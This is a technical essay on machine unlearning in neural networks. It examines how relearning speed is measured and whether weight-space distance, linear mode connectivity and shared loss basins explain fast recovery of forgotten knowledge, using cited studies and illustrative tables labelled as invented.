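# Weight-space distance, shared loss basins and how fast unlearned knowledge is relearned

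## Unlearning, relearning and how recovery speed is measured

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained machine-learning model. The models here are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights through many small corrections, each meant to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Every example shifts many weights a little, so removing its influence requires changing the weights again; it can't be deleted like a row in a database.

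There are several reasons to remove information from a trained model. European data protection law lets people ask for the erasure of their personal data, authors object to models that reproduce their books, and some AI developers want to release models that lack knowledge useful for making weapons. Training a new model without the unwanted data would meet these demands but is prohibitively expensive for a large model, so unlearning methods try to get close to the same result by adjusting the existing one.

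The effect of unlearning often does not last. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that had undergone unlearning of hazardous biology. Its score on multiple-choice questions about the subject fell from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning, a short further round of training, then raised the score to 62.4% using five examples, none of them from the material to be forgotten.

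One explanation for fast relearning is that unlearning may move a network only a short distance in weight space, where each weight is a coordinate, so retraining has little distance to cover. Testing this requires a standard for what counts as forgotten and a way to measure how quickly the knowledge returns.

### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained model

The standard set-up divides the training data into a forget set, which holds the examples to be forgotten, and a retain set, which holds the rest. Training on both produces the original model, with weights θ₀. An unlearning method changes these weights to θᵤ, producing the unlearned model. The retrained model is trained from random weights on the retain set alone. *From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, states this set-up formally for image classifiers.

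The retrained model is the reference for true removal because it was never trained on the forget set. Its correct predictions on those examples must come from what it learned from other data, so unlearning should not aim for a model that gets them all wrong. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) removed 100 images of one person from a celebrity face classifier that was also trained on many other pictures of that person. A model retrained without the 100 images misclassified only 15.3% of them. An unlearned model that got all 100 wrong would differ visibly from one that had never seen them, and could even reveal which images someone had asked to remove.

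Two retrained models will differ somewhat because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) retrained ten models and checked whether an unlearned model fell outside the range those ten spanned.

A retrained reference model is harder to obtain for language models. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls retraining computationally infeasible for modern systems and notes that evaluators rely on substitutes. One solution is to test unlearning on knowledge that a model acquires late in training and with little compute. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, contains questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a finished model on this material, and can make the reference by repeating only the fine-tuning, without the data to be forgotten. Another solution is to use a small model. In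 *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and a second on English alone as the reference for a model that had forgotten Korean.

The terms "forget set" and "retain set" also have looser meanings in this setting. Lee and colleagues point out that work on dangerous capabilities uses curated samples of unwanted and wanted behaviour, which need not be part of the training data. A language model's "retain set" may therefore be a few thousand encyclopaedia passages chosen to represent everything the model should still know.

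### The main families of unlearning method

Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, the reverse of ordinary training. The loss can rise without limit. In the experiments in *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), gradient ascent soon reduced a language model's general abilities to zero and turned its answers to gibberish. Most practical versions add a term that keeps the loss on the retain set low, a combination known as gradient difference.

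Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed, borrows from methods that train a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and keeps only the worse ones. It minimises the average over the forget set of

(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where p is the probability that the current model gives to the answer to be forgotten, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a positive constant. Once p is far below p₀ the expression is close to zero and hardly pushes any further, so the model degrades much more slowly. As β approaches zero the gradient becomes that of gradient ascent.

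Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a network's activations, the intermediate values it computes between input and output. It pushes the activations at a chosen layer towards a random direction for forget-set text and keeps them near their original values for retain-set text. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the method. The paper's first version called it CUT and described steering activations towards a direction computed from contrasting "novice" and "expert" prompts. CUT lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, an open language model, on hazardous biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 58.5% to 57.0%.

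Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another. Lee and colleagues apply an unlearning method such as RMU, then distil the result into a student with random starting weights, so that the student learns the behaviour without starting from the old weights. They also test a variant that uses less compute by only partly scrambling the weights before distilling.

Pruning sets some weights to zero or shrinks them. The simplest version that Siddiqui and colleagues tested zeroes a random 20% of the weights and then fine-tunes on the retain set to repair the damage. A related method, selective synaptic dampening, shrinks the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

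Any of these methods can damage the rest of a model's abilities if applied too strongly. In experiments by Yong and colleagues, one method reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%, but it also reduced accuracy on everything else to 27.55%, compared with 98.74% for a retrained model. When a model has lost this much general ability, its score on the forget set is not evidence of selective removal.

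### Relearning and the data that brings it about

Relearning is fine-tuning an unlearned model so that the forgotten knowledge returns. The data for it falls into four kinds, ordered here by how much they have to do with the forgotten material:

- Part of the forget set. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuned a model on some of the forgotten facts about TOFU's invented authors, left out every item that named a particular book, and then checked whether the model could produce that book's title.
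- Related data from elsewhere. For a model that had unlearned hazardous biology, Hu and colleagues used general paragraphs based on public articles, on the level of "what is influenza A?", which contained no answer to any test question.
- Retain data, meaning examples that the original model also trained on and that nobody asked to remove. In image classifiers even this can bring forgotten examples back.
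- Unrelated data, which shares neither topic nor examples with the forget set.

The borders between the four kinds of data are not sharp, especially in language models. RMU's developers chose general encyclopaedia text as their retain set because biology papers, the obvious choice, tended to bring back the knowledge they were trying to remove. Their retain data is therefore also largely unrelated data. Papers often call fine-tuning on harmless-looking material "benign relearning". *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines the term to require only that the fine-tuning data contain none of the specific items whose return the experimenter tests, so all four kinds can qualify.

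### From relearn time to relearning speed

Timing the recovery goes back to Golatkar, Achille and Soatto's 2019 work on image classifiers. They wanted to test the weights themselves, because weights can still encode an answer that the network no longer outputs. Their "re-learn time" was the number of epochs (full passes through the data) of training on the forgotten examples needed for the loss on them to reach a fixed threshold. Gradient ascent did perfectly on the ordinary test, with 100% error on a forgotten class, the same as the retrained model. But the network relearned the class very quickly, so they concluded that gradient ascent had removed very little information from the weights.

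The measure changed over the following year. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, fine-tuned on the complete dataset and used the original model's loss on the forget set as the threshold. A follow-up, *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (2020), counted iterations (single weight updates) and reported the count relative to the retrained model's.

Testing the geometric explanation requires measuring relearning speed as the number of fine-tuning steps an unlearned model needs to reach a chosen accuracy on forget-set questions. For a fixed fine-tuning procedure and dataset, let θᵤ(k) be the weights after k steps starting from the unlearned weights θᵤ, and let a(θ) be the accuracy of a model with weights θ on a fixed set of those questions. The relearning speed for a threshold τ is the smallest k for which a(θᵤ(k)) ≥ τ, so a lower number means faster relearning.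 When steps are not comparable, researchers count training examples or tokens (the word fragments that language models process) instead.

Other measures summarise the same curve differently. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) trains on the forget set for a fixed five epochs and measures how much returns. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, Tran and Woo (2026) add up, over all the steps, how far the error on the forget set remains above its eventual minimum. Their sum reflects the early recovery of a model that regains most of its accuracy at once and then stalls just below the threshold, whereas a step count would record that model as slow. Counting steps to the threshold also leaves out what happens afterwards. In one of Hu and colleagues' TOFU experiments, recovery peaked and then declined when fine-tuning continued past 40 steps.

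### Why a bare step count means little

The following table gives invented figures for an image classifier that gets 98% of a forget set right before unlearning and 50% after. An experimenter then fine-tunes the unlearned model on the forget set, and does the same with a retrained model. Runs A to D all use the same unlearned model. Run E uses a different forget set, made up of easier images.

| Run | Learning rate | Batch size | Threshold | Steps, unlearned model | Steps, retrained model |
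|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00001 | 32 | 90% | 400 | 4,100 |
| B | 0.0001 | 32 | 90% | 40 | 450 |
| C | 0.00001 | 128 | 90% | 150 | 1,600 |
| D | 0.00001 | 32 | 70% | 90 | 1,900 |
| E | 0.00001 | 32 | 90% | 400 | 420 |

The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. Run B raises it tenfold, and the model that took 400 steps to relearn in run A takes 40. The batch size is the number of examples in each step. Run C needs fewer steps than run A but more data (19,200 example presentations against 12,800), so which run is faster depends on whether speed is measured in steps or example presentations. Run D only lowers the threshold for counting the knowledge as recovered.

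Runs A and E have the same settings and the same counts for the unlearned model, but they support opposite conclusions. In run A the retrained model needs ten times as long as the unlearned model, so the unlearned model had a large head start. In run E the two need about as long as each other, which is consistent with successful removal, because these images are quick to learn even without a head start. Only the retrained model's count, in the last column, distinguishes the two cases. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, name the lack of such a baseline as the main problem with relearning time. They add that some methods deliberately make a model harder to fine-tune, which lengthens the count whether or not any knowledge has been removed.

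Searching over settings can remove part of the dependence on them. Lee and colleagues repeat each fine-tuning run at several learning rates and report the one that recovers most at each point. They also use the control to show a difference that is barely visible in the models' outputs. They trained an original model until its outputs almost matched those of their reference model on both forgotten and retained material. When they then trained both on the forget set, the matched model relearned much faster.

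### Recovering old knowledge and learning it anew

A model's score may rise after fine-tuning because the knowledge survived in the weights or because the fine-tuning taught it again. As an example of the second, Hu and colleagues cite an earlier test of a model that had "forgotten" Harry Potter. The model was fine-tuned on the first three novels, which contained the answers to some of the test questions.

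Deeb and Roger separate the causes by choosing unrelated facts, such as the years of unconnected historical events. They unlearn all the facts, fine-tune the model on 628 of them and test it on 157 others. Since learning the 628 gives almost no help in guessing the 157, a large gain on the 157 must come from what was still in the weights.

Independence of this kind is harder to secure than it seems. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and fine-tuned a language model on a few hundred of them. The model was released before TOFU existed, so its original training data could not have included the answers. Its accuracy still rose significantly on the remaining questions, which were about different people. The questions evidently contained regularities that a model could pick up without having learned any of the facts. In a relearning experiment,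 the same gain would have looked like recovered knowledge.

Comparing with the retrained model also controls for this, because it benefits from such regularities as much as the unlearned model does. Siddiqui and colleagues count unlearning as successful only if, after the same fine-tuning, the unlearned model scores no higher on the forget set than the retrained one. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) applies the same standard to numerical representations of databases of facts. When the models are fine-tuned only on retain data, the retrained model has nothing to learn the forget set from, so its score on that set should hardly change. It may then never reach the threshold, and the table should list it as "not reached", with the number of steps tried.

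Deeb and Roger work with language models of eight billion weights, which they cannot retrain from scratch, so they use the original model as their reference. They divide the unlearned model's accuracy after fine-tuning by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. This ratio measures how much of the original performance has returned, but not how much a model that never had the knowledge would have gained. The method therefore depends heavily on the test facts being independent of the facts used for fine-tuning.

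## Distance, linear mode connectivity and basins: three different notions

Geometric explanations of fast relearning often conflate three claims: the unlearned model's weights are close to the original's, no high-loss region separates the two models, and both models lie in the same basin. Each claim needs a separate definition and measurement, because a pair of models can satisfy one and fail another.

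### Distance

The displacement from the original model to the unlearned model is the vector θᵤ − θ₀, which lists the change in every weight. The distance is its Euclidean length,

‖θᵤ − θ₀‖ = √( Σᵢ (θᵤ,ᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)² ),

where the sum runs over all the weights. This number leaves out the direction of the displacement, and computing it requires no data and no loss. It also grows with the size of the network. Changing every weight by 0.001 gives a distance of 1 in a network of a million weights and about 89 in one of eight billion. A distance therefore means little without a yardstick from the same network, such as how far the weights moved during the original training.

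### Barriers and linear mode connectivity

The linear path between two models consists of all their weighted averages. From the original model to the unlearned one it is

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθᵤ, for t from 0 to 1.

Every point on the path is a complete network that an experimenter can run. The barrier is the largest rise of a chosen loss L above the straight-line average of its two endpoint values:

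B = max over t of [ L(θ(t)) − (1 − t)L(θ₀) − tL(θᵤ) ].

B is never negative, because the bracket is zero at both ends. Two models are linearly mode connected for L if B is close to zero. ("Mode" here means a solution at which training settles.)

The following table gives invented retain-set losses for a ten-class image classifier along two paths from the original model, one to an unlearned model and the other to a retrained model.

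| | t = 0 | t = 0.25 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original to unlearned:** retain loss | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Straight-line average | 0.10 | 0.115 | 0.13 | 0.145 | 0.16 |
| Rise above the average | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 |
| **Original to retrained:** retain loss | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Straight-line average | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.11 | 0.115 | 0.12 |
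| Rise above the average | 0 | 0.795 | 2.19 | 0.885 | 0 |

The barrier is a negligible 0.01 between the original and unlearned models, but 2.19 between the original and retrained models. A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, so averaging the weights of the original and retrained models, both good classifiers, produces one that does no better than guessing.

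Real networks behave like this. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) partly trained image classifiers, made two copies of each, and finished training the copies with the examples in different random orders. They measured the error of 30 evenly spaced models on the line between the two trained networks, and counted a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier. When they made the copies before any training, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing in every network except the smallest. The barrier disappeared when they made the copies later, after 2,000 of 63,000 training steps for ResNet-20, a small standard classifier, and after about 20% of training for the larger ResNet-50.

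### Basins

A basin is a connected region of weight space in which a stated loss stays low. If any curved path counted as a connection, the term would hardly distinguish between trained networks, because researchers had already found curved low-loss paths between separately trained ones. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) therefore requires a basin to be convex, so that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Inside the basin, the loss must on average differ from its mean by no more than a small amount ε, and just beyond the edge it must on average exceed that mean by at least 2ε.

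They tested this on a network already trained to classify photographs. They fine-tuned it twice on each of several new tasks, including chest X-rays and quick sketches, and also trained pairs of networks on the same tasks from random weights. They generally found no barrier between two fine-tuned networks, but clear barriers between two networks trained from scratch, even when both started from the same random weights. They also extended the line through the two fine-tuned networks beyond both of them to look for the edge of the basin. On one task, the error inside the basin averaged 21.1% and typically varied by less than half a percentage point.

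Flat loss along the line between two models is weaker evidence than this, because that line is only one path through the region. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) mapped the loss on planes through three models at a time. They point out that flat loss along the line between each pair does not guarantee low loss in the middle of the triangle.

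Unlearning usually means training an already trained model further, so the results on fine-tuning are a reason to expect the original and unlearned models to share a basin. But ordinary fine-tuning lowers a single loss, whereas unlearning has to raise one loss and hold another steady.

### Every basin belongs to a particular loss

Suppose the forget loss on the path from the original to the unlearned model in the table takes the values 0.10, 0.15, 0.60, 1.80 and 3.00. The retain loss never exceeds 0.16 on the same path, which is consistent with a shared basin of the retain loss. The models cannot share a basin of the forget loss, because the unlearned model's forget loss is high. Whether two models are in the same basin therefore depends on which loss is meant.

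Using the loss on the whole training set doesn't resolve the question, because a small forget set has little effect on the average. If the forget set makes up 1% of the data, the unlearned model's overall loss is 0.99 × 0.16 + 0.01 × 3.00, or about 0.19, even though its loss on the forget set has risen thirtyfold.

The choice of barrier formula also matters here. Frankle and colleagues subtract the plain mean of the two endpoint errors, which works well when the endpoints are about equally good. Applied to the forget loss above, their formula gives a barrier of 3.00 − 1.55 = 1.45, although the loss only climbs steadily from one endpoint to the other. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, introduced the straight-line average for this reason, and their formula gives zero. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding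 Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, measure the rise above the worse endpoint, which also gives zero. The last two formulas give different results if the forget loss climbs early. With a midpoint loss of 2.50, the straight-line formula would give a barrier of at least 0.95 and Cheng and Amiri's would still give zero.

When Cheng and Amiri compare two unlearned models, they set a separate condition for each loss. Along the path between the models, the retain loss must not rise above its straight-line average, and the forget loss must not fall below its own. A barrier in the forget loss is therefore a dip, where a model on the path does better on the forgotten material than the two unlearned models do. Between an original and an unlearned model, the forget loss has to rise somewhere. In the language models that Cheng and Amiri measured, strong forgetting begins only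 after much of the path.

### What a barrier indicates about how a model works

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, linked barriers to the features a model relies on. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance intact. To create dissimilar models, they added a small box to photographs, at a position that indicated the correct class. A network trained on these images relied on the box, and a network trained on the plain images ignored it. They found low-loss curves between the two networks but no straight path without a barrier.

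They then took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on images without it. After fine-tuning with a small or medium learning rate, the network generally stayed linearly connected to its starting point and still relied on the box when it was present. A large learning rate produced a barrier, and the resulting network ignored the box. In a related test with 2,500 clean images, one fine-tuned network could classify images without the box but still relied on the box when it was present. It classified 75.7% of box-free images correctly, but only 23.6% of images with a box in a random position.

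From such results, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two low-loss models rely on different mechanisms if they have no linear connection even after accounting for the architecture's symmetries. (They also built a fine-tuning method that creates a barrier on purpose.) A linear connection does not imply shared mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues note that any two exact solutions of a linear model are connected, whatever features they use. Cheng and Amiri nevertheless treat a linear connection as a sign of shared mechanisms. If the conjecture holds, a barrier between an original and an unlearned model is evidence that the mechanism has changed, but the lack of a barrier does not show whether the mechanism behind the forgotten answers has survived.

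### Close with a barrier, far apart without one

Larger distances and barriers often go together. In Neyshabur and colleagues' experiment on varied photographs, two fine-tuned networks were 193 apart with no barrier between them, while two trained from scratch were 815 apart and had one. On chest X-rays, the distances were 200 and 255, but again only the networks trained from scratch had a clear barrier. Those two distances are too close to predict so sharp a difference.

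Large distances without a barrier are common too. When Frankle and colleagues trained linearly connected copies of ResNet-20, the copies ended up more than half as far apart as the network had moved over its entire training, yet every model on the line between them reached full accuracy. The distance shrank gradually as the copies were made later in training, with no distinct change at the point where the barrier disappeared. They conclude that Euclidean distance has "no clear interpretation". In heavily pruned networks, however, they found that distance and barrier fell together.

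A common starting point doesn't rule out a barrier either. Juneja and colleagues studied many copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the starting weights of the final layer, yet they fell into two groups, with low barriers within each group and high ones between them. Models in one group tended to rely on shared words, a shortcut that wrongly implies "the dog was scared by the cat" follows from "the dog scared the cat". Euclidean distance separated these groups about as well as a barrier-based measure did, so distance is sometimes informative, but it isn't a reliable substitute for measuring the barrier.

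### Reordering the hidden units

Hidden units are the artificial neurons between a network's input and its output. Their order within a layer is arbitrary. If W and b are the weights and offsets leading into a layer, V holds the weights leading out of it, and P is a matrix that reorders the units, then replacing them with

W′ = PW, b′ = Pb, V′ = VPᵀ

leaves the output the same for every input. Each unit moves together with its connections. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number of such reorderings for ResNet-50 at about 10 to the power of 55,109.

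A network with two hidden units is enough to show the effect on distance and barriers. Let r(z) be z when z is positive and zero otherwise, a common activation function known as ReLU. The network

f(x) = 1·r(1·x) + 1·r(−1·x)

computes the absolute value of x. Its incoming weights are 1 and −1, and both outgoing weights are 1. Swapping the units gives incoming weights of −1 and 1 and the same function. But the distance between the two versions is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83, and halfway between them both incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. With squared error measured at x = 1 and x = −1, the loss is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. Two copies of one function have a barrier between them.

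Reordering the units of an unlearned model does not change how fast it relearns the forgotten material. Each weight's gradient depends on the weight's connections, not on its place in the list. If the reordered and unreordered models train on the same batches of data, one therefore remains an exact reordering of the other after every step. They have the same accuracy throughout and reach any threshold after the same number of steps. Reordering does change the distance from the original model, and possibly the barrier, so a developer who had to prove successful unlearning by showing a large distance could pass the test by shuffling the units.

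Entezari and colleagues trained more than 3,000 networks and found that the barriers between independently trained models were close in size to those between one model and copies of itself with randomly reordered neurons. They conjectured that, after suitable reordering, most solutions that ordinary training finds in a wide enough network would lie in one basin.

Ainsworth and colleagues developed fast methods for finding such reorderings. For sufficiently wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, they reduced the barrier to zero. On the much larger ImageNet they reduced it by 67%, and a barrier remained between residual networks of ordinary width even on CIFAR-10. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) also reports that a notable barrier remains between convolutional networks, the usual type for images, after reordering.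 A failed search can't refute the conjecture, though, because nobody can try all the orderings.

The conjecture matters for retrained models. Ainsworth and colleagues also aligned two networks trained on different, unbalanced parts of an image collection, and the average of the two had a lower test loss on the combined data than either network. A retrained model is trained on most of the original model's data, so reordering its units might likewise bring it into the original model's basin for the retain loss, even though it was never trained on the forget set. If it did, sharing a basin after alignment would not be evidence that a model has kept the knowledge it was meant to forget.

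### Rescaling the weights

ReLU networks have another symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged, because the ReLU function r satisfies r(αz) = α·r(z) for positive α. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) uses this symmetry to construct infinitely many weight settings with identical behaviour.

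In the absolute-value network, dividing the incoming weights by ten and multiplying the outgoing ones by ten gives incoming weights of 0.1 and −0.1 and outgoing weights of 10. This version is about 12.8 away from the first but again computes the same function. At the midpoint between them, the incoming weights are 0.55 and −0.55 and the outgoing weights are 5.5, so the network outputs 3.025 times the correct answer, and the squared error is about 4.1.

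Rescaling can also bring two models very close together while leaving a barrier between them. In the version with small incoming weights, swapping the units moves the weights by only 0.28, and the midpoint still outputs zero for every input. Using a factor of 1,000 instead of ten shrinks the distance to 0.0028, but the barrier stays at 1. No distance is small enough to rule out a barrier in every ReLU network.

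Unlike reordering, rescaling changes how the network learns. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that rescaling can change the derivatives with respect to the weights arbitrarily. A single active unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v outputs vwx. A small step of gradient descent changes the product vw by an amount proportional to v² + w². That sum is 2 in the first version and 100.01 in the rescaled one, so a step at the same learning rate changes the rescaled network's output about 50 times as much. If the rate is low enough for both to train stably, the rescaled network relearns in far fewer steps, though both started with identical outputs. Relearning speed therefore depends on how the weights represent a function as well as on the function itself.

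Extreme rescaling is unlikely to arise by accident. Entezari and colleagues set this symmetry aside because ordinary training tends to balance the sizes of the weights. But someone could deliberately rescale a model to influence a distance measurement or a relearning test.

### Which models the measures can compare

Both symmetries complicate comparisons because distance and barriers depend on how two networks number and scale their units. Two models trained from the same checkpoint, a saved set of weights, start with the same numbering and scale. Many small updates then change what each unit computes but are unlikely to make units swap places. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports that a single reordering can align two networks throughout their training, which would be hard to explain if the units kept swapping places.

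Distance and linear mode connectivity can therefore be informative about relearning only among models trained from the same checkpoint, without reordering or rescaling. Even these models may not share a basin, as the BERT results show. They can also be far apart with no barrier between them, like the ResNet-20 copies. Experiments are needed to determine whether either measure predicts relearning speed among such models.

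Most unlearned models belong to such a group, since unlearning methods generally start from the original weights. A model retrained or distilled from new random weights does not. It would be far from the original model even if it had learned exactly the same things, so its distance is a poor target for an unlearning method to match. The usual reference models for TOFU are an exception because they share a checkpoint with the original model, so their distances from the original model are comparable with those of the unlearned models.

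## The argument from a shared basin to fast relearning, premise by premise

Siddiqui and colleagues report that two measurements on image classifiers predict how well an unlearned model resists relearning: its distance from the original model, and the linear mode connectivity between the two. The explanation usually offered for such a link has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Unlearning moves the weights only a short distance from the original model.
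2. No barrier separates the unlearned model from the original.
3. Fine-tuning pushes the weights back toward the original model.
4. A few fine-tuning steps are therefore enough to restore the forgotten performance.

The conclusion depends on the step size, the fine-tuning data and the threshold for recovery, but none of these appears in the premises.

### What counts as a short distance

Premise 1 needs a unit of length, and the natural one for relearning is the fine-tuning step, so a displacement is short if a few steps could cover it. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) measured displacements in a LLaMA language model of about 1.2 billion weights. Gradient ascent moved the model by 0.875, while pruning neurons that were more active on the forget set than on the retain set moved it by 120.6. The premise may therefore hold for gradient ascent but not for this kind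 of pruning. It certainly fails for distillation into a randomly initialized student.

The premise also assumes that relearning must return to the original model's weights. Any weights that produce the forgotten answers would do, and some may be closer to the unlearned model than the original weights are. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) doubt that developers can protect a model by increasing the distance relearning must cover, because pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for many tasks.

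### What a barrier would obstruct

Premise 2 must refer to the loss that fine-tuning minimises, so if the model is fine-tuned on retain data, only a barrier in the retain loss is relevant. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that models that share their early training are often linearly connected, so such barriers should be uncommon after mild unlearning. Heavy pruning or a large learning rate can still produce one.

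A barrier doesn't necessarily prevent relearning, though. Fine-tuning moves downhill from wherever it starts and need not follow the straight line back to the original model, so it may go around a barrier on that line. The lack of a barrier doesn't ensure relearning either, because the retain loss may not slope down toward the original model. The barrier is zero if the loss falls steadily along the line back, but also if it stays level or rises steadily because the unlearned model has the lower retain loss.

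### The push back in a quadratic model

Premise 3 can be derived under simplifying assumptions. Suppose that the original weights θ₀ minimise the fine-tuning loss L, and that the unlearned model is close enough for L to be approximately quadratic. Write δ for the displacement from θ₀, and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ₀. Then

L(θ₀ + δ) ≈ L(θ₀) + ½ δᵀHδ,

and the gradient is Hδ. A step of gradient descent at learning rate η subtracts η times the gradient, which turns δ into (I − ηH)δ, where I is the identity matrix. After k steps the displacement is

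δₖ = (I − ηH)ᵏ δ₀.

The eigenvectors of H are directions in which this process runs independently. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the curvature in that direction, each step multiplies the remaining displacement by 1 − ηλ. Shrinking it from d to ε therefore takes

k = ln(d/ε) / (−ln(1 − ηλ)) ≈ ln(d/ε) / (ηλ)

steps, where the approximation holds if ηλ is small. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the distance and in inverse proportion to the curvature.

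*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (Chang and Khanna, 2026) uses the same linear step, with the Hessian of a small batch in place of H. It applies the step to unlearning, not relearning, and assumes that the gradient of each training example is zero at the trained minimum.

The following table gives an illustrative calculation for two invented models and is not based on any published experiment. The learning rate is 0.1, and a model counts as recovered once it is within 0.5 of the original.

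| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial distance | 4 | 1 |
| Curvature λ in that direction | 1 | 0.01 |
| Initial rise in the fine-tuning loss, ½λd² | 8 | 0.005 |
| Barrier on the line to the original | 0 | 0 |
| Distance left after 20 steps | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Steps to recovery | 20 | 693 |

Model A starts four times as far away but recovers about 35 times as fast. Doubling its distance to 8 would add only seven steps. It would need 693 steps only if it started about 10³¹ away, far outside the region where the quadratic approximation is valid.

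The barrier is zero for both models, because a quadratic bowl never rises above the straight line between two points on it. Linear mode connectivity therefore can't account for any difference in relearning speed in this setting. The initial loss can be used to predict which model will recover quickly, because A performs badly on the fine-tuning data while B's performance is almost intact.

Curvature in other directions also matters, because it limits the learning rate. If the largest curvature in any direction is λ_max, gradient descent diverges unless η is below 2/λ_max. Suppose models A and B also have a direction with curvature 100, along which unlearning did not move them. A learning rate of 0.1 would then multiply any error in that direction by −9 at every step. Lowering the rate to 0.01 restores stability, but model A then needs 207 steps and model B about 6,930. The number of steps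 therefore depends on the curvature along the return direction relative to λ_max.

Rosati and colleagues build on this constraint. They quote step counts that guarantee a given accuracy for any sufficiently smooth loss. For ordinary gradient descent, the count grows in proportion to maximum curvature and to the square of distance. For the best possible method of this type on a convex loss, it grows in proportion to distance and to the square root of maximum curvature. Both counts depend on distance far more strongly than the logarithm does, because they cover the worst shapes of loss, including ones that flatten out along the way. A prediction based on distance is therefore better supported when the curvature along the route is unknown, but it is a prediction about the worst case. They also show how to raise a network's maximum curvature without changing its outputs, which slows fine-tuning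 even though the network has lost no knowledge. They prove that an informed attacker can undo this change by enlarging the network somewhat.

### No obstacle is not a pull

The main objection to the argument is that premises 1 and 2 do not support premise 3. The absence of a loss barrier means that the weights can return, but not that training will move them back. Where the retain loss is flat, λ is zero and each step leaves the displacement unchanged, so retain-only relearning never brings the weights back, however close they are.

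Such directions are easy to find in a language model. Each weight in a linear layer multiplies one input activation, so its gradient has that activation as a factor. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues note that weights whose inputs are active on forgotten content but inactive on retain data receive no gradient from retain data, so relearning on retain data alone leaves edits to them in place. They add that the argument holds only to first order and weakens when the fine-tuning data include forget-set examples, which activate those inputs again.

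*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) makes a related point about the limits of retain data in its analysis of unlearning that trains on random labels for the forget set. Also training on the whole retain set can restore the unlearned model's agreement with a retrained model on that data, but the two models may still disagree on similar inputs outside it.

Successful unlearning could even end at a point with no pull at all. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, derive where a retrained model would lie if it were in the same basin as the original. Let ρ be the forget set's share of the training data, H_R the Hessian of the retain loss and g_F the gradient of the forget loss, both at θ₀. If θ₀ minimises the loss on all the data, then to first order

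θ_retrained − θ₀ ≈ (ρ / (1 − ρ)) H_R⁻¹ g_F.

For a forget set of 1%, the leading factor is about 0.01, so this point may be very close to the original model. In the quadratic approximation, no barrier separates the two. Because the point is a minimum of the retain loss, the retain gradient there is zero, and retain-only fine-tuning would not move a model from it. Premises 1 and 2 are both true of that model, yet it completely resists retain-only relearning.

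The formula also corrects premise 3's claim about where retain-only fine-tuning leads. It moves the model toward a minimum of the retain loss, which need not be the original model. The two coincide if every training example has zero gradient at θ₀, as Chang and Khanna assume. Otherwise, within this basin, fine-tuning moves the model toward the retrained solution.

### Where a pull could come from

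Defenders of the argument can reply that unlearning rarely ends at a minimum of the retain loss. Most methods damage the rest of the model somewhat, and repairing that damage requires a gradient. In Chen, Hsieh and colleagues' experiments on TOFU, the LLaMA model scored 0.199 for general usefulness after gradient ascent, compared with 0.596 for a model trained without the forget set. Fine-tuning on retain data raised the score to 0.598. During this fine-tuning, extraction strength, which measures how much of a forgotten answer a model can complete from its opening words, rose from 0.086 to 0.284.

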